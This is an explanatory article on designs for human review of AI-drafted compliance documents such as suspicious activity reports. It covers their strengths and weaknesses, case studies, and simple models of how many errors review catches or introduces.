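# Human review of generative AI output in compliance work: designs, accuracy and credibility

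## What does it mean to put a human reviewer over generative AI output?

Human review of generative AI output is a control in which a person reads a draft written by an AI system, corrects any errors, and approves it before the organisation uses it. Generative AI systems, usually large language models, produce new text or other content from a prompt. Banks, drug makers, law firms and government departments use human review for documents for which they are legally responsible.

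### The documents and the harm a wrong sentence does

Compliance work is how an organisation meets its legal or regulatory duties and shows that it has met them. Much of this work produces written documents. A bank that suspects money laundering files a suspicious activity report (SAR) with its national financial intelligence unit, which in the United States is the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). Listed companies file disclosures with securities regulators. Drug makers keep the specifications, procedures and production records that set out how they make each product. US brokerage firms review their marketing and client messages under the rules of FINRA, the industry's self-regulator. Those rules also apply to AI-generated text. Plyler (2025) notes in *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI* that even a chatbot's answers can count as customer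 communications that the firm must review and keep.

A single wrong sentence in a SAR matters because an investigator starts from the bank's narrative without most of the supporting documents. Most of the form consists of fields and check boxes, and the narrative is the only place for free text. The FFIEC, the council that sets common standards for US bank examiners, expects the narrative to explain who did what, when, where and how, and why the bank finds it suspicious. It says that incorrect or disorganised narratives make further analysis "difficult, if not impossible". The bank may attach only one spreadsheet of transactions. It keeps the other supporting documents for five years and hands them over on request.

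The customer cannot correct the record either. In September 2026 US regulators told banks that they may discuss possible fraud with a SAR's subject as long as they do not reveal that the report exists, according to Law360's *Banks Can Discuss Fraud Without Disclosing SARs*. The reviewer at the bank may be the last person for a long while who sees both the sentence and the evidence.

Banks still have reasons to want help with this writing. The review *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025) describes it as slow, subjective and inconsistent, which leads to late filings and uneven quality. *Co-Investigator AI* (2025) presents a set of language-model agents that assemble risk indicators, transaction details and regulatory background into a structured narrative. Its designers intend for an investigator to review and refine the narrative.

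### What the terms mean

A hallucination is content that a model presents as fact although its sources do not support it. NIST, the US standards agency, prefers the word "confabulation". Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) explains that the problem arises because a language model predicts the next word from statistical patterns in its training data, and a likely continuation can be false. NIST's definition is a little wider than the usual one, since it also covers output that departs from the prompt or contradicts the model's earlier output.

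"Human-in-the-loop" has several meanings. In 2019, a European Commission expert group defined it as the capability for a person to intervene in every decision cycle of a system, and Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* adds that this is often neither possible nor desirable. FINRA uses the phrase more loosely. Its 2026 oversight report, as summarised in Goodwin's *FINRA's Annual Guidance Spotlights AI* (2026), lists "human-in-the-loop validation" as an example of ongoing monitoring, alongside logging prompts and outputs. A firm could satisfy that wording by reviewing samples after the texts have been sent.

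For documents, it is useful to define human-in-the-loop strictly, as a design in which an output takes effect only after a person has reviewed and approved it. In a human-on-the-loop design, outputs take effect without prior approval while a person monitors them and can step in. Either can work well or badly. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) stresses in its *Checklist on human intervention of ADM* (2026) that the effectiveness of oversight depends heavily on its design and on how an organisation carries it out. Some organisations mix the two by routing, using a stated rule to send some drafts to a reviewer and release others without individual review.

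Machine-learning researchers also use "human in the loop" to describe a different practice, in which developers of language models pay people to compare or rate outputs and then use those ratings to adjust the model. A rater's mistake is one of thousands of ratings, so it has only a slight effect on the model's future outputs. In compliance work, a reviewer checks a particular text at the time of use, so any false sentence the reviewer misses in a filing stays there.

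Sign-off is a named person's recorded approval, which makes that person answerable for the output. It usually follows review but is separate from it, because someone can sign a document without reading it.

The catch rate of a review is the share of defective drafts whose defect the reviewer finds and corrects. If ten drafts in a batch contain a defect and the reviewer corrects seven, the catch rate is 70 percent. The other three contain escaped errors, meaning defects that remain in the output at release. An organisation rarely knows how many defects its drafts contain, but it can measure the catch rate by planting known defects, called seeded errors. Researchers have seldom run such tests on compliance staff, so most available catch rates come from neighbouring fields such as medicine, consulting and financial analysis.

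### From the four-eyes rule to a model that drafts

The idea of a second reader is much older than AI. Firms required two signatures on a cheque long before software could enforce the rule. Under the "maker-checker" or "four-eyes" principle, banks' systems now hold a transaction entered by one employee until a second employee confirms it. Auditors call the general form separation of duties. It takes extra time and effort, but it guards against fraud as well as error because a thief would need an accomplice. The military uses a stricter version for Minuteman missile crews, in which both officers must agree that a launch order is valid and each must turn a separate key.

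Some professions have their own forms of human review. A drug maker's quality unit must review production records before a batch leaves the plant. In law firms, senior lawyers read what juniors write, and Macfarlanes' *Human-in-the-loop* calls the review of AI drafts "a natural extension" of that supervision. It compares the model to a junior team member who can draft and summarise but whose work needs checking.

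Reviewing a model's draft is similar in some ways to checking an analyst's draft, but the reviewer may be the only person who thinks about the case before the document goes out. With an analyst drafting and a manager checking, two people would have done so. To keep a four-eyes check when a model drafts, the organisation would need to add a second reader.

Generative AI can also give the checker more to review. A human maker's writing speed used to limit how much reached the checker, but a model can produce text faster than anyone can read it. Most of that text may be fine, which makes attention hard to sustain. Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reports that bank leaders have begun to worry about staff who stop noticing the mistakes of models that are usually right. This is a concern about automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough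 checking, or to miss what it fails to flag.

The style of a model's prose is a poor guide to where a reviewer should look for errors. A junior's draft often has a vague phrase or a clumsy paragraph where the writer did not understand the file, and a manager learns over time which colleague is careless with dates. Model prose is about equally smooth whether or not the content is right. NIST attributes much of the danger of false content to its confident tone, which leads users to believe it and act on it. This is the agency's reasoning about risk, not a measure of how often it happens.

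Finally, a reviewer who doubts a sentence written by a colleague can ask what it meant and where it came from, and the colleague may remember or admit to having guessed. A model asked the same question generates a new answer, which may not match how it produced the sentence. *Co-Investigator AI* tries to address this by attaching written reasoning and confidence scores to its narratives. These can point a reviewer towards the evidence, but they are also model output, so the reviewer has to check them against the records too.

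### Four kinds of defect

Invented facts, such as court cases, books or payments that never existed, are the best-known kind of error. In principle they are easy to check, since the reviewer can look for the item and fail to find it. The Government of British Columbia's *How to review generative AI outputs* tells staff to verify names, dates, statistics, quotations, and references to laws and policies against original documents. It also warns that a link in a draft may lead to a real page on an unrelated subject, so the reviewer has to open the source and read it.

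Misreported figures are harder to spot because the thing described is real and only the number is wrong. *KONTOGRAPH* (Abolfadl, 2026) describes an experimental anti-money-laundering system of the same name for instant euro payments, tested on about 1.56 million simulated payments. At one stage the system counted one earlier payment for every account that had made none, because a database query treated an empty result as a row. Code review missed the error, and an automated test found it. The count was used in the detection model and did not appear in a report, but a narrative that quoted it would have given a new account a payment history. A reviewer can catch this kind of error only by checking the underlying transactions, because the system's own summary would contain the same wrong number.

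A reviewer who checks every sentence of an AI draft can still miss what the draft leaves out. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found a serious omission when it inspected a small manufacturer of homeopathic drugs in October 2025. The firm had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and production records. According to FDA's warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), it had also shipped products without process validation, the evidence that a manufacturing process reliably yields what it should. The firm replied that it had not known of the requirement because the AI agent "never told" it. Careful reading would not have helped a reviewer who didn't know the rule either. A checklist solves part of this problem by letting the reviewer check whether each required item is present. For a suspicious activity report, the FFIEC's list of who, what, when, where,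 why and how can serve as that checklist. The reviewer still needs judgement to decide whether the narrative leaves out the one circumstance that makes a pattern innocent.

The fourth kind of defect is a rule wrongly applied to correct facts. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers split their deposits to stay below that threshold, which is known as structuring. Suppose a draft correctly lists four cash deposits of $9,000 but wrongly concludes that the bank must file a SAR because each one is below the threshold. According to the compliance publisher RiskTemplate (2026), FinCEN's further answers on SAR filing, issued on October 9, 2025, require a bank to have reason to believe that the customer meant to evade the reporting rule. A restaurant may make the same four deposits when it banks its weekend takings. The reviewer can look up the rule, but needs to know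 the customer and the trade to decide whether it applies.

The term "hallucination" covers invented facts and many wrong figures, but excludes most omissions and misapplied rules. A reviewer who has learned to look only for hallucinations will miss many other errors.

System designers can make the factual checks easier by tying each sentence to its evidence. *Auditing fraud-specific edge features in graph attention models for interbank fraud surveillance* (2026) proposes a SAR generator that may describe a transaction as suspicious only if its contribution to the detection model's score exceeds a set threshold. Contribution is measured with SHAP, a method that divides a model's score among its inputs. This gives the reviewer a specific payment to look up, but a payment can pass the threshold even if the sentence describes it incorrectly. Abolfadl objects that nobody can check attributions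 of this general type against an account, and prefers statements such as "removing these two payments moves the score below threshold".

Yet KONTOGRAPH got exactly such statements wrong. It drafts fragments of SAR narratives from counterfactuals, which describe what would have had to be different for the alert not to arise. Some counterfactuals name particular payments, while others name only an aggregate indicator. Abolfadl had used one template for both, and for the aggregate kind it produced the sentence "The alert rests on 0 related payment(s)". There were indeed no related payments, so a reviewer who checked only the numbers would have let the sentence through. But its wording presents payments as the basis of the alert, and so a text meant for a regulatory filing claimed evidence that did not exist.

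Abolfadl fixed the error by making the generator treat the two forms differently and state that an aggregate indicator does not by itself identify conduct to report. Abolfadl also regards fluent text about non-existent evidence as characteristic of automated report writing. One case is weak evidence for that, especially since the sentence came from a fixed template and no language model was involved. If anything, the template made the error easy to deal with, because it repeated the same words every time, with a conspicuous zero in the middle, and one correction removed every instance. A language model could make the same unsupported claim in different words in every draft, probably without the zero.

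### Accuracy and credibility

An output is accurate if it agrees with the facts, its sources and the rules it applies. It is credible to the extent that a regulator, client or reader believes it. A document can have one quality without the other, though people often expect human review to deliver both accuracy and credibility.

Deloitte's Australian firm produced a report that its client accepted as credible although it was inaccurate. In July 2025 the client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, published the 237-page review of the Targeted Compliance Framework, a scheme for penalising welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The review cited research papers that do not exist and quoted a passage that was not in the federal court judgment it cited, as Paoli (2025) recounts in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*. The errors came to light when Chris Rudge,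 a Sydney University researcher, read in the review that a law professor at his university had written a book he had never heard of, on a subject well outside the professor's field.

A revised version disclosed the use of a generative AI system, and Deloitte maintained that the findings and recommendations still stood. In a letter of apology to the department, Deloitte (2025) conceded that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Readers had trusted the report as the work of a firm that checks what it publishes. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) page records another round of corrections to the revised report in February 2026.

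Accuracy without credibility is less obvious. Suppose a bank is right about a customer and files a complete form whose entire narrative is "suspected money laundering". The statement is true, but it gives an investigator no reason to believe it. Mondaq's *SAR Quality Over Quantity* gives this phrase as an example of a narrative that does little to help investigators. According to the article, timelines, customer interactions and departures from the customer's expected business help them judge quickly whether a case is worth pursuing.

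A reviewer's corrections change the accuracy of AI output, but a signature can change its credibility even if the signer corrected nothing. Verfassungsblog (2025) asks whether the mere presence of a human brings accountability or is largely symbolic. Under European data-protection law, a decision about an individual still counts as solely automated if the person who approves it does so routinely and has no actual influence on the result, according to guidelines cited in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* by AEPD, the Spanish data-protection authority.

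## Where can the reviewer stand, and how does each design work?

An organisation can place a reviewer during drafting, before release or after release, and can give that person every draft or only some. It also decides what the reviewer sees besides the text, such as the bank's own records. These choices lead to six designs, which an organisation can combine.

### Approval of every output before release

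In the simplest design, each draft waits in a queue until a named person approves it. US brokerage firms have long handled advertising this way. Under FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public*, a principal (a qualified supervisor) must approve each "retail communication" before the firm uses it. The term covers written messages that reach more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. Some, such as posts in interactive online forums, are exempt from advance approval.

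The reviewer of an AI-drafted SAR would see the draft beside the alert, the transactions and the customer's file. The reviewer can approve the draft, edit it, reject it or escalate it to a senior colleague. The software blocks filing without an approval, and it should cancel the approval if anyone changes the text afterwards. The log then records who approved which version of the text, and when. Corrections improve later drafts only if someone passes them to the people who maintain the prompts and the model.

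This design works well against invented facts and misreported figures, provided that the reviewer opens the sources. It works less well against omissions and misapplied rules. If a model adds reports to the queue faster than staff can read them, filing deadlines also give staff a reason to read less carefully. According to *Co-Investigator AI*, US banks have 30 calendar days from first detecting suspicious activity to file a report, or up to 60 if they have not identified a subject.

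### Approval in stages

A reviewer can also approve parts of a document as the system builds it. The reviewer might first see a table of extracted facts with a link to each source, then an outline, then the full text, with each step starting only after the previous one is approved. A wrong amount is easier to fix in the table, before the model has repeated it in the narrative and drawn a conclusion from it.

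*Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* (2025), from the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, the territory's banking regulator, describes how one bank in the regulator's test programme split fraud investigation reporting into two tasks, data extraction and report writing. The bank focused the language model on extraction, where it expected more consistent results. The account mentions no human check between the two tasks, but that would be a natural place for one.

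Checking for omissions may need a separate stage. In *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing*, Eser, Gozin and colleagues (2025) tested a system that summarises laboratory and animal studies for applications to begin human drug trials. An experienced writer scored the first drafts above 89 percent for correctness in every section, but as low as 32 percent for completeness. Every draft left out a mandatory laboratory analysis of the doses. The study's proposed workflow therefore benefits from a separate verification step that traces statements to their sources and checks for missing content.

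Software can also check the work at a given stage. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) puts a fixed rule checker between a language model and the analysts in a financial-sector security centre. The model proposes a plan for responding to a cyberattack, and the checker applies three types of rule: an action must be present, one action must come before another, or an action needs approval. If a plan consists only of restoring an infected computer, the checker inserts an earlier step to collect forensic evidence, because restoring the machine could destroy that evidence. It then removes the restoration step because nobody has approved it, and logs both changes with the rule behind each.

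On 200 real incidents, the checker removed 466 unapproved actions from two models' plans. All the violations concerned approval because the incidents never triggered the other rules, so the test provides little evidence about whether the checker catches missing steps. The test also used action plans, and a regulatory narrative is harder to reduce to a list of actions, though a checker could still refuse a SAR draft that lacks a date range or a total. Barbieri and colleagues found that adding the same policy text to the prompt sharply increased one model's violations and slightly reduced the other's. This is a good reason to enforce the policy in separate software, which works the same way whichever model writes the draft.

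Staged approval also needs a final reading. A model can describe a correct table of payments misleadingly, and a reviewer who has already approved the table may not expect this.

### Review by exception

In review by exception, a person sees only the drafts that a rule selects. The reviewer gets the draft, the evidence and preferably the reason for the selection. Only the selected drafts wait for a decision, and the others go out without review. For those, the log has to record the rule, its version and any score behind the choice, or nobody can later reconstruct why a document went out unread.

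Another bank in the HKMA programme used a model to decide whether information found about a name referred to its customer. The model could label the information "relevant", "irrelevant" or "not sure", but it was poor at recognising "not sure" cases because its training data contained too few of them. The bank added an uncertainty threshold that sent ambiguous cases to compliance experts and used their decisions to refine the model.

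FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) proposes a different basis for selection. It would end the requirement that a principal approve retail communications before use, and would let each firm decide in written procedures which categories need approval. FINRA's reasons include the speed and volume of AI-generated messages. Firms should consider factors such as the product's complexity, the preparer's experience, any investment recommendation or performance data, and the firm's record of past problems. A firm that does not review everything beforehand would have to train its staff, document the training and check that staff follow the procedures. The comment period closed on September 11, 2026.

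The Hong Kong bank selects cases for human review by the model's uncertainty, while FINRA's factors mostly concern how much harm a message could do. The difference matters when a model gives a wrong output a high confidence score. A false statement about a complex fund would then pass an uncertainty threshold, but a rule that sends all complex products to a person would still have it reviewed.

Neither basis is good for finding omissions. If a model lacks information about a required test or misinterprets a rule, its reported confidence may not be low. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) proposes a policy for routing fraud cases between automatic resolution and human review, but leaves open when an organisation should accept an AI investigator's verdict automatically. Organisations therefore need evidence from their own cases to choose thresholds.

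### Sample review after release

In this design, the documents go out first and a reviewer later reads some of them. The reviewer cannot block a document but can correct or withdraw it, and can stop the system if the same fault keeps appearing. A bank can amend a SAR, although an investigator may already have acted on the first version. FINRA's current rules allow this design for letters to 25 or fewer retail investors and for messages to institutions. FINRA also runs its own spot checks, in which a firm must hand over the communications FINRA requests.

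Where a review sample comes from matters as much as its size. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026) tested language models on alerts that arise when a customer's name resembles one on a sanctions list. The model either dismisses each alert or escalates it to a person. The paper argues that the sample for human review should come from the dismissed alerts, because that is where the risk is. A person will already be looking at the escalated ones.

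The same study shows how easily people can overlook a sign of error in a small sample. In the pilot, a simple rule that should have made no mistakes missed 1.8 percent of cases, because of two customers. The researchers did not investigate, and the cause later turned out to be an error in how they had generated the test data. A compliance team that finds one odd result in a sample can be just as tempted to dismiss it as noise.

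Sample review suits defects that repeat. The drug summaries always left out the dose analysis, so a reader who knew it was required would have noticed within the first one or two documents. Sampling will probably miss a payment that the model invents once in a thousand reports. One Hong Kong bank replaced sampling with a language model that analysed every case narrative. This covers every case, but the bank then depends on how well that model recognises errors.

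### Independent double work

In this design, the reviewer works from the evidence and records a view before seeing the AI's assessment. *DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes a tool for assessing documents such as grant proposals and academic papers, which hides the AI's assessment until the reviewer has finished. The tool then shows the two assessments side by side and marks the differences. For each criterion, it gives the AI's reasons, an excerpt from the document and the relevant guideline. The reviewer can annotate the AI's assessment and flag faulty reasoning, and the tool logs these comments and uses them to improve later assessments.

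DOCUEVAL evaluates documents that already exist, so a bank would have to adapt the method for drafting. Before opening the draft, an analyst might only need to note the subject, the dates, the total and the reason for suspicion, rather than write a whole second narrative. The software would block approval until the analyst had entered these notes and resolved any disagreement between them and the draft.

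Of the six designs, this one should be best at exposing omissions and misapplied rules, because the reviewer arrives with an independent list and conclusion. However, the analyst has to do part of the work that the model was supposed to save, and the design cannot help with a circumstance that both the analyst and the model have overlooked. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated their tool on one simulated review of a research paper. They did not run the controlled experiment needed to test whether people catch more errors when they decide first.

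### Two-level sign-off with escalation

Bank of Singapore uses AI to draft reports on how wealthy clients got their money. According to Finextra's *Bank of Singapore deploys agentic AI tool*, relationship managers review and refine each draft, then submit it to internal review teams, who assess it as part of the bank's anti-money-laundering controls. This restores the second human reader that the four-eyes principle requires.

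The first reviewer can edit the draft, reject it or pass it to the second, who can approve it or send it back. Both must approve the draft before it is released. An escalation rule should specify who decides when the two disagree and which findings go straight to a senior compliance officer. The log should record both decisions and the text as it stood at each one. If the second reviewer sees only a clean final version, nothing in it shows which sentences came from the model and which from a colleague who knows the client.

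A relationship manager and a central team can complement each other as reviewers. The relationship manager may notice that a report omits the sale of a family business, but has a commercial interest in keeping the client. The central team has more distance from the client and usually knows the rules better, though it may know only what is in the file. Neither will find a wrong figure if both read it from the same faulty summary, and each may check less because the other is also checking.

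A second level of review can find a fair amount that a qualified person has already approved, as FINRA's figures show. A principal must approve a communication before the firm files it with FINRA, whose staff then review it. Among 1,315 filings from 2023 to 2025 that contained certain fund rankings or performance comparisons, the staff found 176 noncompliant, or about 13 percent, which FINRA considers relatively low. The figure is not specific to AI-written text, and it is not a catch rate, because nobody counted the faults that the principals had already corrected.

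The table compares the six designs. Its last two columns are based on how each design works, not on a trial of all six on the same documents.

| Design | What the reviewer sees | What blocks release | Suits | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every output | Each full draft with its evidence | No recorded approval | Invented facts, wrong figures | Omissions |
| Approval in stages | Facts, outline and text in turn | An unapproved stage or failed check | Wrong figures, missing required items | Misleading wording added late |
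| Review by exception | Drafts that a rule selects | A pending decision, for selected drafts only | Defects that the rule anticipates | Confident errors, omissions |
| Sample review | Some documents after release | Nothing, unless the team stops the system | Repeated defects | Rare defects |
| Independent double work | Evidence first, then the draft | No independent view on record | Omissions, misapplied rules | Anything absent from the evidence |
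| Two-level sign-off | The draft, then the edited version | Either approval missing | Misapplied rules, gaps in client knowledge | Errors in a shared source |

### What the log keeps and where corrections go

FINRA's rule requires a firm to keep a copy of each retail communication, the dates of use, the name of any principal who approved it, the approval date, and the source of any statistical table or chart. The list does not include the draft or the principal's changes, so an examiner can establish who approved a message but not whether that person corrected anything. To learn from its reviews, an organisation has to keep the AI's draft, the final text and each edit between them, even if the law does not require it.

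It also needs a record of what produced the draft. According to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), the monitoring practices FINRA describes include logging prompts and outputs and recording the model version. The version matters because a new model may make different mistakes from the one reviewers are used to. The HKMA adds audit trails that link a model's answers to their source material, so that a person can check them quickly.

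A written procedure cannot replace these records. In *AI-accelerated End-to-End Framework for Rapid Professional Upskilling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Ogburn (2026) describe a process for AI-drafted training material with automated checks, expert review and a permanent audit trail. They published mixed results from the automated checks, which found no invalid references among 268, but only five of ten chapters met the target for how the teaching builds up. They acknowledge that the expert sign-off is "fully specified but not yet fully evidenced in execution records". Training courses are not regulatory filings, but an examiner who found the same gap at a bank could not tell whether the experts had read the drafts.

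Sorting edits by type helps because a raw count makes a hundred improved phrases look like more correction than one removed payment. *SOCpilot*'s checker identifies the rule behind every change, so its users can count violations by rule. A reviewer could likewise mark each edit as an invented fact, a wrong figure, an omission, a misapplied rule or a matter of style.

Reviewers' corrections can be used to improve later drafts in several ways. If a draft repeats an outdated threshold, someone can replace the document the model took it from. If a draft omits an item, someone can add a field to the template or a new automated check. Retraining the model on reviewed documents has the broadest effect, but that effect is harder to inspect. One bank in the HKMA programme trained a model on 1,000 annotated narratives for suspicious transaction reports, the Hong Kong equivalent of SARs. Its scores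 on BLEU and ROUGE, two measures of how closely a text's wording matches a human-written reference, rose from below 0.02 to above 0.86, which the HKMA calls excellent performance. The model had learned to write like the bank's experts, but a narrative with one wrong amount would score almost as well as a correct one.

Feedback also passes the reviewer's blind spots on to the system. A correction gives the system a better example, but if the reviewer misses an error, the approved text enters the collection of good examples with the error still in it. Before reusing approved documents for training, an organisation would do well to check a sample of them more thoroughly than the original reviewer did.

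### A case in Co-Investigator AI

Co-Investigator AI, presented by its designers in September 2025, combines reviewer approval of every output with automated checks along the way. Suppose an alert concerns an older customer who has started sending large payments to a new acquaintance. The system first gathers the transaction records, account details, customer identifiers and risk signals, and turns them into structured summaries.

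Next, a component called the AI-Privacy Guard uses a smaller language model to find and mask names and other sensitive details before the case goes to an outside model. The outside model then works on the pattern of payments without receiving the customer's identity.

The system then estimates the type of crime. One set of tools searches the records for warning signs such as unusual access or atypical payments. Statistical models that combine many decision trees compare these signs with past cases and produce a ranked list of crime types with confidence scores. In this example, financial exploitation of the elderly and a romance scam might both rank highly. A planning agent uses the list to start specialised agents, which might examine payment speed, high-risk countries, unusual locations or the text of messages. Another agent can look for relevant news and sanctions notices.

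A drafting agent combines the findings into a narrative, and the Privacy Guard restores the real details so that the investigator can check them. In the paper, the guard also masks them again before the text goes to outside feedback systems or "review interfaces". Anyone who builds such a system has to exclude the investigator's own screen from this second masking, since nobody can check a masked name against an account.

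An automated compliance check then compares the amounts, dates, places and identities in the draft with the structured case data, and the description of the crime with the specialised agents' findings. It also looks for elements that the regulations require. This should catch a wrong total or a missing date range before the investigator starts reading. But the check relies on data from the same intake step as the draft. If that step dropped a payment, it would be missing from both, and only an investigator who opened the original records would notice.

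The check sends any discrepancy to a feedback agent, which flags it for the investigator, who then edits the narrative in a secure editor. The designers say they did not want an "approve-and-go" system, but they describe no specific finding that would block filing. A bank would have to add that block, along with a rule on who may override it.

The feedback agent records the investigator's changes for use in later drafts. The system's memory also holds earlier SAR narratives, and the compliance check compares new drafts with approved ones for consistency. An error the investigator misses could therefore become part of the standard for later drafts. The designers list comprehensive audit trails for each agent as future work, so the published design does not yet let an examiner trace every sentence through the agents that contributed to it.

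### What the six investigators rated

Six investigators at one financial technology company, all with several years' experience, rated the drafts on a scale from 1 to 5. The drafts averaged 3.52 for narrative completeness and 3.06 for efficiency, which the designers convert to 70 percent and 61 percent.

The percentages come from dividing each score by five, so the lowest rating, 1, counts as 20 percent. If 1 counted as zero and 5 as 100, the same scores would be 63 percent and about 52 percent. A score of 3.06 is just above the middle of the scale. The paper's conclusion nevertheless describes the drafts as "70% complete on average" and the time savings as "around 61%".

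The ratings do not show how much time the drafts saved, because the investigators only judged how much time a draft might save. The paper does not report how many minutes they spent with or without one. A completeness rating of 3.52 also does not mean that 70 percent of the required facts were present. The investigators were rating drafts, so the scores do not measure how many errors they would have caught in review or how many would have remained in a filed report. The paper does not give the number of drafts or compare them with narratives that people wrote unaided.

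The designers' experience with plain prompting may be more useful to a bank that is considering a simpler system. They gave raw case data to general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. The drafts were coherent in simple cases but became unreliable when a case involved several people, overlapping crimes or a long transaction history. The models invented contacts and transactions even when instructed to add nothing. Checking and correcting the drafts took as much time as the models saved in writing them. The paper gives no figures for this, and the models are now several generations old, so a current one may do better. The designers' comparison is still the right one because it includes the reviewer's time.

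### Have later deployments counted the remaining errors?

No later compliance deployment appears to have a published count of errors in its final, reviewed documents. In the HKMA's report, published a month after Co-Investigator AI, participating banks cut preparation time for suspicious transaction reports and case narratives by 30 to 80 percent, and users rated 86 percent of AI outputs favourably. The regulator says quality held steady or improved, but does not give the number of errors in the finished reports.

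*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a live anti-money-laundering system that gives three full-time analysts an AI-written narrative with each alert. In its first month, 89 percent of alerts proved worth pursuing, against 61 percent under the older rules, while the monthly number of alerts rose from 211 to 302. The analysts said the narratives made sorting alerts less tiring. These results concern the choice of cases and don't show whether the narratives were right. The analysts may also have judged some alerts more suspicious because they had read a fluent explanation of why they should.

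The drug-application study by Eser and colleagues has the most detailed count of defects, but only for first drafts. They report that drafting took 97 percent less time than writers estimated for manual work, and that they found no "critical regulatory errors". Yet their definition of a critical error includes omitting the mandatory dose analysis as an example, and every draft omitted it. A single assessor scored the drafts, and the study did not compare finished documents.

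This measurement can be done. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) counts wrong numbers, citations of policies that do not exist, and statements the evidence does not support. It found rates of 11 percent for wrong numbers and 14 percent for invented policies in a model without access to retrieved documents. These counts describe model output before human review. A bank could run the same counts on its drafts and on the filed versions, and add a checklist for omissions, to learn how many of these errors its investigators had removed.

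## How much error can a review step remove in principle?

An organisation can predict the share of documents it will release with an error if it knows the share of drafts that contain a defect (q) and the reviewers' catch rate (s). Reviewers miss a share 1 − s of the defective drafts, so the share of documents released with an error is q(1 − s).

If a bank's AI writes 1,000 drafts and 8 percent of them are defective, reviewers who catch 60 percent of the defective drafts will correct 48 of the 80, and the other 32 will go out with an error. Either halving the AI's error rate or raising the catch rate to 80 percent would reduce that number to 16.

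### Finding, fixing and spoiling

A catch rate combines two steps, because a reviewer has to notice a defect and then correct it properly. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of payment reviews in the US food-aid programme, assumes that software flags 80 percent of detectable errors and that staff correct 80 percent of the real errors it flags, which removes 64 percent of detectable errors. If staff review only flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions reach the target in the simulation when either rate is lowered to 60 percent, and 21 do when either is raised to 100 percent.

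The second step can fail surprisingly often. In *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, Bishop and McDaid (2008) asked 13 professionals and 34 accounting students to correct a spreadsheet with 42 planted errors. One formula pointed to the wrong cell on another sheet. 38 percent of the professionals corrected it, while 46 percent found the error but replaced the formula with another wrong one.

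Reviewers can also introduce errors into correct drafts. If they do this to a share f of those drafts, the released error rate becomes q(1 − s) + (1 − q)f. At the hypothetical bank, an f of 1 percent adds errors to about nine of the 920 correct drafts, bringing the total to 41.

Review does more harm than good when it introduces more errors than it corrects. With 8 percent of drafts defective and a catch rate of 60 percent, this happens when f exceeds about 5 percent. If the AI improves until only 1 percent of drafts are defective, the limit falls to about 0.6 percent at the same catch rate. Needless rewriting that did little net harm with an early system can therefore make a later system's output worse.

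Translation gives an idea of how large this term can be. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) compares how translators and language-technology experts edited machine-translated specialist texts. The experts left 131 errors, including 33 they had introduced into correct passages. The translators left 190, including 26 they had introduced. The experts corrected more of the machine's errors but introduced slightly more new ones, although the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

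A reviewer who checks a false alarm against the records and leaves the text alone loses time but does no other harm. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's judgements of teaching videos. They disagreed with 44 percent of the planted errors and 10 percent of the correct judgements. At the invented bank, those rates would mean 35 justified alarms and 92 false ones.

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) shows why a high detection rate does not guarantee more accurate answers. In this study, one AI model answers questions, a reviewer accepts or rejects each answer, and the model revises the rejected ones. When the model reviewed its own answers, it detected the most errors, but it also rejected 35 percent of the correct answers, and accuracy did not improve significantly. A reviewer from another model family detected fewer errors but produced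 the only significant gain in accuracy.

The self-reviewing model rejected 18 correct answers but did little damage because it changed only 3 of them, all of which became wrong. A compliance officer who edits the draft directly changes every correct answer they reject.

### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose the hypothetical bank adds a second reviewer who also catches 60 percent of errors. If the two reviewers miss errors independently, the second catches 60 percent of the 32 errors the first missed, leaving 12.8 on average. If they tend to miss the same errors, and the second catches only 20 percent of those 32, an average of 25.6 remain.

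The worse result can occur even when the second reviewer is as good as the first. For example, 40 of the 80 defects might be easy ones that every reviewer finds, such as a wrong date. The other 40 might be hard, perhaps because the draft omits something that few people would think to look for, and each reviewer finds only one in five of them. The first reviewer then finds all the easy defects and 8 hard ones, which is 60 percent of the total. The 32 that remain are all hard, so the second reviewer finds only a fifth of them, even though that person would also have caught 60 percent of the original 80.

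In the 1980s, the software researchers Eckhardt and Lee showed that separately written versions of a program tend to fail on the same inputs. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended their analysis to versions written by different methods. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) then applied the idea to people looking for faults. If two similar reviewers each miss a particular defect with probability θ, both miss it with probability θ². Over all defects, the average of θ² exceeds the square of the average θ by the variance of θ. Two similar reviewers therefore do as well as the independence calculation suggests only if every defect is equally hard to find.

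Littlewood and colleagues illustrated this with students who searched two railway signalling programs, each with eight planted faults. Students who read the code missed 42.6 percent of the faults on average. Two such readers would both miss 24.4 percent, compared with 18.1 percent if their misses were independent. The figures for two readers are calculated from individual results, since the students did not work in pairs.

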